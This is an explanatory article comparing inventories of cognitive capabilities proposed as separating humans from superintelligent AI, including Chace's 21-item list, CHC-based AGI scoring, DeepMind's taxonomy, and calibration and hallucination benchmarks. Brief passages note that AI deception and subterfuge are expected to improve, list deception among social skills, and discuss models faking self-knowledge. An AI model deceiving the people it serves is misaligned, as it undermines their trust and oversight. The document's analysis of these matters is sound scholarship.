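# Cognitive capabilities said to separate humans from superintelligent AI: self, reasoning, world models and social competence

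## The list of 21 human capabilities and its forerunners

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that performs far above humans across virtually all domains. Such a machine would presumably need the abilities that people have and machines now lack. Several authors have tried to identify these abilities in capability inventories, which list the mental abilities they propose a machine must have to count as generally intelligent or superintelligent.

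Calum Chace published one such list in the Forbes article *The Road to Superintelligence* (November 2025). There are more than eight billion humans and fewer than half a million chimpanzees, and Chace argues that humans decide the chimpanzees' fate because humans are more intelligent. Creating superintelligence would put humans in the chimpanzees' position, so he wants to know which capabilities still separate people from the machines that may follow them.

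Chace also cites radiology as a cautionary example. About a decade earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had declared that radiologists would soon lose their jobs. Chace writes that machines now read scans better than people do but have not replaced radiologists, who also discuss the scans with colleagues, make decisions and pass on their findings, in a hospital where conditions keep changing. He finds it surprisingly hard to specify everything that radiologists do and machines cannot.

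### The 21 items

Chace sorts his capabilities into four groups and, under each item, makes a claim about the machines of November 2025.

| | Capability | Chace's claim about machines |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **Self and agency** | |
| 1 | Conscious phenomenal experience | No accepted evidence that they experience anything |
| 2 | Volition | Goals come from training or instructions; preferences are shallow and easy to steer |
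| 3 | Self-modelling and identity | Memory often ends with the session; weak links to past choices |
| 4 | Planning, and meaning-making over time | Summarise stories well, struggle to keep up themes and motives |
| 5 | Sensorimotor grounding | Might reach superintelligence without a body, but a body would help |
| 6 | Curiosity-driven exploration | Work in pre-defined sandboxes; rarely find novelty that transfers |
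| 7 | Aesthetic sense and taste formation | Generate narratives very well, lack anchored judgment and preferences |
| **B** | **Knowledge creation and reasoning** | |
| 8 | Robust scientific method and axiom revision | Optimise within a given frame; seldom propose tests that would overturn it |
| 9 | Causal discovery and variable invention | Keep to the variables supplied; struggle to tell correlation from causation |
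| 10 | Handling ambiguity, and prioritisation | Snap to neat answers; miss badly specified tasks |
| 11 | Hunches and intuition | Can guess, but without conviction that something useful is near |
| 12 | Analogy and cross-domain transfer | Spot patterns, miss the relevant relationships and constraints |
| 13 | Meta-cognition and epistemic virtues | Voice caution, but often misjudge confidence and persist mechanically |
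| 14 | Deception and subterfuge | Brittle for now; will improve as machines get smarter |
| **C** | **World modelling and planning** | |
| 15 | Rich physics world models | Analysis breaks down outside training conditions; handling of objects is brittle |
| 16 | Counterfactual planning | Plan for obvious consequences, ignore possible hidden constraints |
| **D** | **Social understanding and norms** | |
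| 17 | Human and societal modelling | Converse convincingly, falter with sarcasm and shifting coalitions |
| 18 | Normative reasoning | Follow rules in a brittle way; inconsistent when principles collide |
| 19 | Pragmatism and common sense | Articulate, but stumble over irony, euphemism and local politeness |
| 20 | Cultural grounding | Lack grounding in symbols, culture and history |
| 21 | Institutional and legal agency | Mimic the text of policies, cannot accept obligations over time |

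Chace argues that if and when machines acquire all 21 features on the list, superintelligence will have arrived, "or very nearly". Chace adds that the list is unlikely to be comprehensive.

Chace offers no tests or scores, and the items differ in kind. Causal discovery is an ability that an examiner could test by setting a machine a task. Phenomenal experience, the felt quality of pain or awe, is a state, and Chace acknowledges that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how to test for it. Institutional and legal agency depends partly on other people, since better thinking alone cannot bind a machine to a contract if no court will hold it to one. Most entries also describe a weakness of degree. Machines "seldom" question the frame, "often" misjudge their confidence and "usually" settle too fast. Without a threshold, two readers could disagree about whether the same improved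 system still lacks an item.

### Two finishing lines

Chace defines superintelligence as an AI system that can perform any cognitive task an adult human can. Many other authors call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *AGI*, its briefing on definitions, that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

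Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR notes that some definitions use an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits, instead of abilities. Chace thinks the term has so many meanings that people should probably stop using it.

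The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a much higher standard for superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defines it as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom leaves open whether it is conscious, so his definition doesn't require the first item on Chace's list. He excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they accomplish things no individual can, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

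Chace requires the machine to match an adult human, while Bostrom requires it to do much better than the best people. Chace's wording is also ambiguous. If "an adult human" means a typical adult, the machine doesn't need to be good at proving new theorems. If it covers anything at least one adult can do, the machine has to equal the best mathematician and the best diplomat at once, which no person has done.

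The two lines arguably lie close together in practice. Chace expects his superintelligence to be dramatically superhuman at reading, chess and mental arithmetic from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more general argument in *If We Succeed* (2022). He rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines overtake people, pointing out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program has the opposite profile. He argues that by the time AI systems were general across all branches of cognition, their advantages in speed, memory and input bandwidth would almost certainly have taken them far beyond humans in many areas. This makes Chace's "very nearly" easier to accept, but it does not show that such systems would reach Bostrom's line, because "many areas" is less than "practically every field" and faster reading does not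 obviously increase wisdom.

### Earlier lists

People have been drawing up such lists for almost as long as there have been electronic computers. Turing (1950) compiled one from his opponents' claims while defending the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In what he called "arguments from various disabilities", opponents conceded that machines might do everything he had mentioned but insisted that no one would ever make one do X. Turing offered about sixteen candidates for X. Some are whimsical, such as enjoying strawberries and cream or falling in love. Others would fit into Chace's table with little change: having initiative, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, being the subject of its own thought, and doing something really new.

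Turing's main answer was that people form these beliefs by induction from too small a sample. They have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and capable of little variety, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He thought many of the limits came from tiny storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He considered the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour just another way of saying that they lack storage.

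Turing then discussed some of the items individually. He divided mistakes into errors of functioning, where a part fails, and errors of conclusion, where the output is false. A machine that reasons by induction from evidence will sometimes make errors of conclusion even when all its parts work. He also considered whether a machine could think about itself. When a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, it is natural to call the equation its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine could be its own subject matter if it helped to write its own programs or predicted the effects of changes to its own structure. He expected machines to do this in the near future.

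Turing also suspected that many of the objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made that argument in 1949, when he said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing observed that no demonstration will impress someone who holds this view, because any method the machine uses will be mechanical and so will seem "rather base".

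The first of these replies does not apply to Chace, because he says "currently" where Turing's opponents said "never", and he expects at least some of the gaps to close. The point about consciousness does apply to part of his list. He gives phenomenal experience its own item, but he also includes it in others, where he says that machines produce hunches without "genuine curiosity", "only look purposeful" and "simulate caution verbally". A machine could produce excellent hunches, by any measure of which lines of research succeed, and still fail item 11 as Chace words it. For such items it helps to separate the part that a test could settle from the part that belongs with item 1.

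The next list came from cognitive science and drew on experiments. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) described abilities that people have and the neural networks of the day lacked. Two of them appear in infancy. The first is intuitive physics: at two months or earlier, babies expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through one another. The second is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Three more make fast learning possible: building causal models that explain what one sees, compositionality (making new ideas out of parts one already has) and learning-to-learn (using earlier tasks to speed up new ones). The last is the ability to use these rich models quickly enough to act in real time.

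Their best-known illustration is the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A network called a DQN, which learned only from the screen and the score, played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had played for about two. Improved versions soon reached 83% and then 96%, but the one that reached 83% was still below 3.5% after two hours of play, barely better than pressing buttons at random. Two of the paper's authors each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

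One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human has years of experience with objects and games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. Their reply is reasonable. On that reading, *Frostbite* is good evidence that people bring something to the game that the DQN lacked, but it cannot show whether a machine would need this built in or could learn it from enough earlier experience. Lake and colleagues take no position on where the ingredients come from.

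Russell's list is shorter and concerns engineering. In 2019, Russell, in *Human Compatible*, wrote that several breakthroughs had to happen before anything resembling superhuman machines could exist. Interviewed that November by Wiederstein (2019) for getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named four:

- real rather than superficial understanding of human language;
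- the ability of a system to manage its own thinking, so that it thinks about what is useful;
- cumulative learning of concepts and theories, so that it does not always start from scratch;
- reasoning and planning over long time scales.

Russell considered the last the most important. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. People cope by planning at dozens of levels at once, from a slight turn of the wheel to a week's project or a career. In 2019, machines were mostly unable to create such levels for themselves. Russell declined to say when the breakthroughs would come. His favourite example of a failed prediction is that of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard conceived the neutron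 chain reaction the next day.

### Absent, necessary, sufficient

These authors make different kinds of claims. A capability is absent if machines do not have it today. It is necessary if no machine could be superintelligent without it. A set of capabilities is sufficient if any machine with all of them would be superintelligent. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence. Testing current systems can show that a capability is absent, but not whether it is necessary.

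Sensorimotor grounding, the fifth item in Chace's table, is a capability he thinks machines lack but does not consider necessary for superintelligence. It lets people correct their picture of the world through touch, movement and the physical results of what they do. In the same entry, Chace allows that AIs might achieve superintelligence as "brains in a vat", with a body merely making it easier for them to shape the world. He still includes grounding in the set of 21 capabilities that he thinks is sufficient, or nearly so, for superintelligence. A machine might therefore become superintelligent with only 20 of the 21, so the number of missing capabilities does not measure how far machines have left to go.

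This concession is less secure than it looks, because Chace says under cultural grounding that words get their meaning partly from embodiment. If that is right, and if superintelligence needs cultural grounding, it may need a body after all. Alternatively, a machine might be able to get from text and video what people get from having a body. Chace does not say which of these is true.

Lake and colleagues were more careful about the scope of their claims. They said that most learning systems of the time lacked their ingredients, at least in combination, but they did not claim that the ingredients were sufficient, calling them "hardly the only ingredients needed". They limited their claim of necessity to systems meant to learn as people do, and said that their paper had little bearing on AI that does not try to imitate people. They quoted the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which remarks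 that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds. Burnell and colleagues likewise think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to artificial systems.

Whether an item is necessary also depends on how superintelligence is defined. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the most capable AI systems should be expected to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. Bostrom's definition allows for such failures because it covers only "practically every field". Chace's definition uses the word "any", so, taken literally, it excludes a machine that cannot do even a single cognitive task that adults can do.

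Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to support, and Chace's own opening example shows the difficulty. Hinton's forecast in effect treated reading scans as sufficient for replacing a radiologist. Machines acquired that ability, but the radiologists stayed because their job included a good deal that nobody had written down. A list of 21 items could fail in the same way, since an author who lists the gaps that come to mind cannot know how many are missing. Burnell and colleagues, and before them a group around the Center for AI Safety, tried to reduce that risk by starting from what psychologists have found in people.

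## Inventories built from psychology and how they are scored

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns that work into a scoring system for machines. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

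### Where the domains come from

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, named after three psychologists. CHC rests on factor analysis. Psychologists give a large group of people many different tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests go together. They then look for a small number of underlying factors that would produce those correlations. In the basic model, a person's score on one test is a weighted sum:

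score = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + e

Each F is the person's level on one factor, each a, called a "loading", is how heavily the test draws on that factor, and e covers chance and anything specific to the test. If vocabulary, spelling and comprehension tests all load heavily on the same factor, psychologists infer that a shared ability underlies them and name it, for example, "verbal ability".

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges cognitive abilities in a hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, sit at the bottom and group into broad abilities, such as reasoning or processing speed. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, so the theory places a single general factor at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that almost all major intelligence tests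 that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards it by the 2000s, but they also point readers to published criticism of the theory.

Factor analysis relies on differences between people, which matters when researchers apply its results to machines. If nearly all adults do something equally well, their scores do not vary and no factor appears, however essential the ability is. Remaining the same person from one day to the next, one of the 21 capabilities on Calum Chace's list, may be an example. The correlations also describe only humans. A person who excelled at mathematics and could not form new memories would be a rare neurological case, but GPT-5 had that combination.

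### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

A cognitive profile is a system's separate scores on each capability, as opposed to one total. These are the two that Hendrycks and colleagues published:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback |
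| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All sound tasks, most visual tasks, half of those combining senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All four points for avoiding invented facts; two of six for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception, some of image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, part of voice quality |
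| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Both profiles are jagged, meaning that scores vary greatly between capabilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but 28 of the other 70. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this pattern to training data. They argue that models do well where vast amounts of text help them, and badly at what the paper calls foundational cognitive machinery.

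Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples rather than supply a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. In one example testing theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe, want and intend), Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know. Another example tests whether the model invents facts by asking for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

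This approach has an advantage over a fixed test, because a developer can train a model on a published set of questions without giving it the general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions and check whether the system still performs well. The disadvantage, which they acknowledge, is that two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

It is also unclear what a human would score. The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but the paper adds that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested dimension, rather than someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on rhythm or mental rotation, so a score of 57% does not mean 57% of the way to an ordinary adult. The scale also stops short of superintelligence in the usual sense, ending at roughly the level that Chace calls superintelligence in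 his weaker use of the word.

### What ten points each implies

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight to reward breadth. They call this one of many possible configurations and say other weightings could be reasonable.

The weights within the domains have odd consequences. Theory of mind is worth two points of the hundred and planning is worth one, so together they count for as much as hearing speech sounds, keeping a beat and judging music combined. Planning a journey through three cities under constraints counts for as much as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Stuart Russell considered long-range planning the most important missing breakthrough, so he would presumably have given it more weight.

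Social ability does appear elsewhere in the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues count cognitive empathy as part of common sense, and they treat recognising emotions in faces as necessary for describing images well. Neither self-knowledge nor normative reasoning (working out what ought to be done when values, duties or rules conflict) has a domain. The closest the scheme comes to measuring self-knowledge is the four points for not inventing facts, which a model could earn by knowing more as well as by recognising what it does not know.

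The boundaries between domains matter as much as the weights. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics are three domains that together make up 30% of the total. Combining them into one domain, "what a person learns at school", would leave eight equally weighted domains and lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 47% with the same answers. There are reasons in CHC for separating the three in people, but it is an open question whether those reasons hold for a machine that learned all three from the same text.

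### DeepMind's taxonomy and the human yardstick

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on a wider range of research, including mental tests, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Their taxonomy has ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or suppressing a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because each requires several basic ones to work together.

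The taxonomy counts forgetting as an ability because clearing out wrong or outdated information makes the rest easier to find. It lists deception among the social skills, with a warning that deception could be harmful. Creativity is not a separate faculty because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate and score it objectively. They think researchers can test processes that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

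Tests under this scheme measure what a system accomplishes, not how. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, for example, but these are mechanisms of the human brain, so Burnell and colleagues ask only how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. They depart from this rule for reasoning, where they say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. Answers alone do not always show whether a system reasoned or matched patterns. Unfamiliar problems make this easier to judge, though not certain, because memorised patterns are less likely to fit them.

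The evaluation protocol has three stages. First, examiners give the system a broad set of tasks, each testing a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for humans, and they should stay private so that no developer can train on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, the examiners establish a human baseline by giving a stated group of people the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. The proposed group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages form the system's profile.

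Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Percentiles fix this and make scores easy to interpret. A system at the 70th percentile for attention did better than 70% of the people tested.

Percentiles are harder to interpret across several faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may consist of different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The real share is higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but a system with this profile would still be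 more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with. Even fewer people would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at that level would match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but they would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full scope of what humans can do.

A percentile also stops rising once a system beats everyone, so it cannot distinguish a machine slightly better than the best person from one that is far better. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapts parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test, for AI models, then addresses this limit with a harder "AIQ" benchmark of similar tasks whose difficulty rises far past human limits. Measuring superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's sense would require a scale of this kind.

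### Filling the gaps in the tests

The profiles in DeepMind's paper describe hypothetical systems, because good tests did not yet exist for much of the taxonomy. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. They asked for new benchmarks in the five areas with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000.

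GAUGE won one of the grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty then declines to answer. The researchers ran it on eight models from four families, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry for executive functions that has models draw up staff schedules and scores the result from 0 to 100 against a computed optimum.

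A schedule is easy to score objectively, but making one also takes arithmetic and careful reading, so a low score might not reflect poor planning. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Oliveira (2026) is unusually open about this problem, and warns in the subtitle of *The Metacognitive Probe* that his benchmark is "not a validated metacognition scale". The benchmark, also on Kaggle, has five tests of whether a model's confidence matches its correctness. Winning a prize does not validate a benchmark, and calculating a percentile requires giving the same tasks to a representative sample of people, not only to AI models.

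Chance also makes scores uncertain, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly, especially on tasks with many steps. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark aimed at this problem. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time they are asked (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One correct answer is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person, since a person who can name the day after Tuesday can nearly always do it again.

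### Scales of difficulty and scales of levels

Another approach is to rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales that each run from 0 to 5 or more. They include logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge, and the modelling of other minds. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

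Such a score depends on the rubrics and how GPT-4o applies them, not on which people were sampled. It can exceed the human maximum as long as someone can write harder questions. The ratings can also reveal poor construct validity, for example by showing that a test of reasoning mostly demands specialist knowledge.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote its AI Capability Indicators (2025) for policymakers. Experts described five levels of performance on each of nine scales, with level 5 equivalent to human ability, and judged which level existing AI had reached. In the first release, which reflected the systems of late 2024, they rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. The five levels are easy to explain, but they are too coarse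 to show a year's progress unless AI reaches the next level in that time.

The four inventories treat several of the capabilities that Chace thinks machines lack very differently:

| Capability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | ADeLe | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | No domain | Metacognition: knowledge of one's own limits, memory and tendencies | Metacognition: telling what one knows from what one does not | Metacognition and critical thinking |
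| Causal reasoning | No domain; touched on in induction and common sense | Problem solving, with causal knowledge under memory | No scale of its own | No scale of its own |
| Planning | 1 point, under reasoning | Executive functions | No scale of its own | No scale of its own |
| Theory of mind | 2 points, under reasoning | Social cognition | Mind modelling and social cognition | Social interaction |
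| Normative reasoning | No domain | No faculty; following social norms is a social skill | No scale of its own | No scale of its own |

Of the five capabilities, only theory of mind has a place in all four inventories, while normative reasoning has no heading in any of them. Burnell and colleagues come close to explaining why when they set aside propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They count alignment with human values and appetite for risk as propensities, which they call critical to study but outside the scope of a taxonomy of capabilities. That is reasonable for a system's willingness to behave well. But a system can be good or bad at working out which of two conflicting duties should prevail and giving reasons, so this looks like a capability.

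### From a profile to a single number

Hendrycks and colleagues obtain 57% by adding up the ten domain scores, so points gained in one domain make up for points lost in another. They argue against reading the total this way, comparing a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the profile of domain scores as well as the total.

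Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation based on the power mean. Write each domain score as a fraction s between 0 and 1, and choose an exponent p:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

GPT-5's fractions in the ten domains are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, 57%. With p = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the fractions, which gives about 0.70, and squares the result to get 49%. Lowering p reduces the score of an uneven profile. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the fractions' product, and GPT-5 scores 0 because one of its fractions is 0. As p goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the fraction for the weakest domain.

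Each exponent reflects a view about how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Under the ordinary average, a point gained in mathematics fully makes up for a point lost in memory. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so going from 1 to 2 in a weak domain helps as much as going from 5 to 10 in a stronger one, and a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. If a new version of GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage, with everything else unchanged, its average would rise from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

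Fourati calculates M(p) for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He considers even the 24% optimistic, because the domain scores are themselves sums that hide weaknesses. For instance, GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules.

The stricter measure depends heavily on how it treats zeros. A single zero makes the result 0 for every exponent at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With that floor he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, where the true value is 0. (He also takes GPT-5's total as 58%, which makes his figures too high by up to one percentage point.) A floor of one hundredth would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the averaged measure to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award only whole points, so their scores cannot show whether GPT-5's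 memory storage deserved a millionth, a hundredth or zero.

Fourati supports his figure by comparing it with scores on other hard tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. The comparison is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of AGI measure different things, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores would be higher if its designers had made the puzzles slightly easier.

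How far strengths make up for weaknesses probably depends on the work. A model hardly needs to store memories to prove a theorem in one sitting, but it needs to do so constantly to run a project for six months. If so, no single exponent suits every kind of work, and any total loses information that is in the profile. Burnell and colleagues accordingly report a profile of the ten faculties without combining them. They still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. They suggest that statistical models that account for each task's difficulty may do this better than a simple average.

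### Testing the model or the whole system

An AI product usually combines a trained model with a harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and an interface. A model that cannot store memories may still save notes to a file, and one that gets a date wrong can look it up.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to cover for a serious weakness and so creates a brittle illusion of generality. One is to use working memory in place of long-term storage by putting everything a model might need, such as an entire codebase, into its context window, the text it can take in at once. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights,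 the numbers it learned in training. The second contortion is search, which compensates for unreliable recall but also hides the lack of a memory that grows with the system's own private experience.

One objection is that people also rely on external aids, and a doctor who checks a dosage in a reference book is still competent. Burnell and colleagues' rule that tests concern what a system does, not how it does it, supports this objection. Under that rule, a model that uses a notes file to recall last month's decisions as well as a colleague would counts as remembering them. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than they seem, because they also make a claim about performance when they predict that the workarounds will fail on long tasks. Anyone can test that prediction by giving a system with notes and search a job that lasts for weeks. If the system succeeds, the word "contortion"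 describes only its design and not how well it performs.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how their products work, and the parts may be hard to separate. A model tested alone would also behave differently from the product people use. The researchers acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence an examiner attributes to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

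Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, its score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues think that examiners will have to decide which tools to permit for each test, and that people in the human baseline should at least have the same ones. Otherwise, a system with internet access could be ranked by percentile against people answering from memory.

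## Knowing one's own abilities and inner states

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give self-knowledge a separate domain. A self-model is a system's representation of its own abilities, states, tendencies and situation. A single score for self-knowledge would be hard to interpret, because a system can represent one of these parts well and another very badly. Examiners can test the four parts separately, because each has its own facts to check the answers against.

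| Part | What the system gets | What the examiner measures | What would count as faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what one knows | A question, with the option to decline or to state a confidence | Whether confidence matches the share of right answers | Hedging every answer equally |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | A description of a situation, before facing it | Whether the prediction matches what the system then does | Predicting what any similar system would do |
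| Reporting inner states | A question about its current processing | Whether the report changes when the state changes | Repeating how people talk about their thoughts |
| Knowing one's situation | Questions about what it is, which tools it has and who reads its output | Whether the answers fit the actual set-up | Reciting facts learned in training |

Faked self-knowledge is a serious worry with language models. They have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people express doubt, predict their own reactions and describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing sentences like these whether or not the sentences match anything happening inside them.

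### Stated confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score turns a set of such statements into one number:

Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²) / N

Each p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and each o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

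Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A reports 95% confidence every time and gets a Brier score of 0.27, where lower is better. Model B reports 70% every time and scores 0.21. Model C reports 95% for its seven right answers and 20% for its three wrong ones, and scores 0.01. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but that requires only an estimate of its average accuracy, and its uniform confidence doesn't show the user which three answers to check. Model C's confidence does, because it is lower for the wrong answers.

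The best expected score comes from stating the probability one actually has, without exaggerating or hedging. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Many tests don't ask for probabilities and only count right answers. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, made this point when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering.

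The firm calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. This removes a problem with the four points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for not inventing facts, which a model can earn simply by knowing more. In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely:

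| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Month reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October 2026 |
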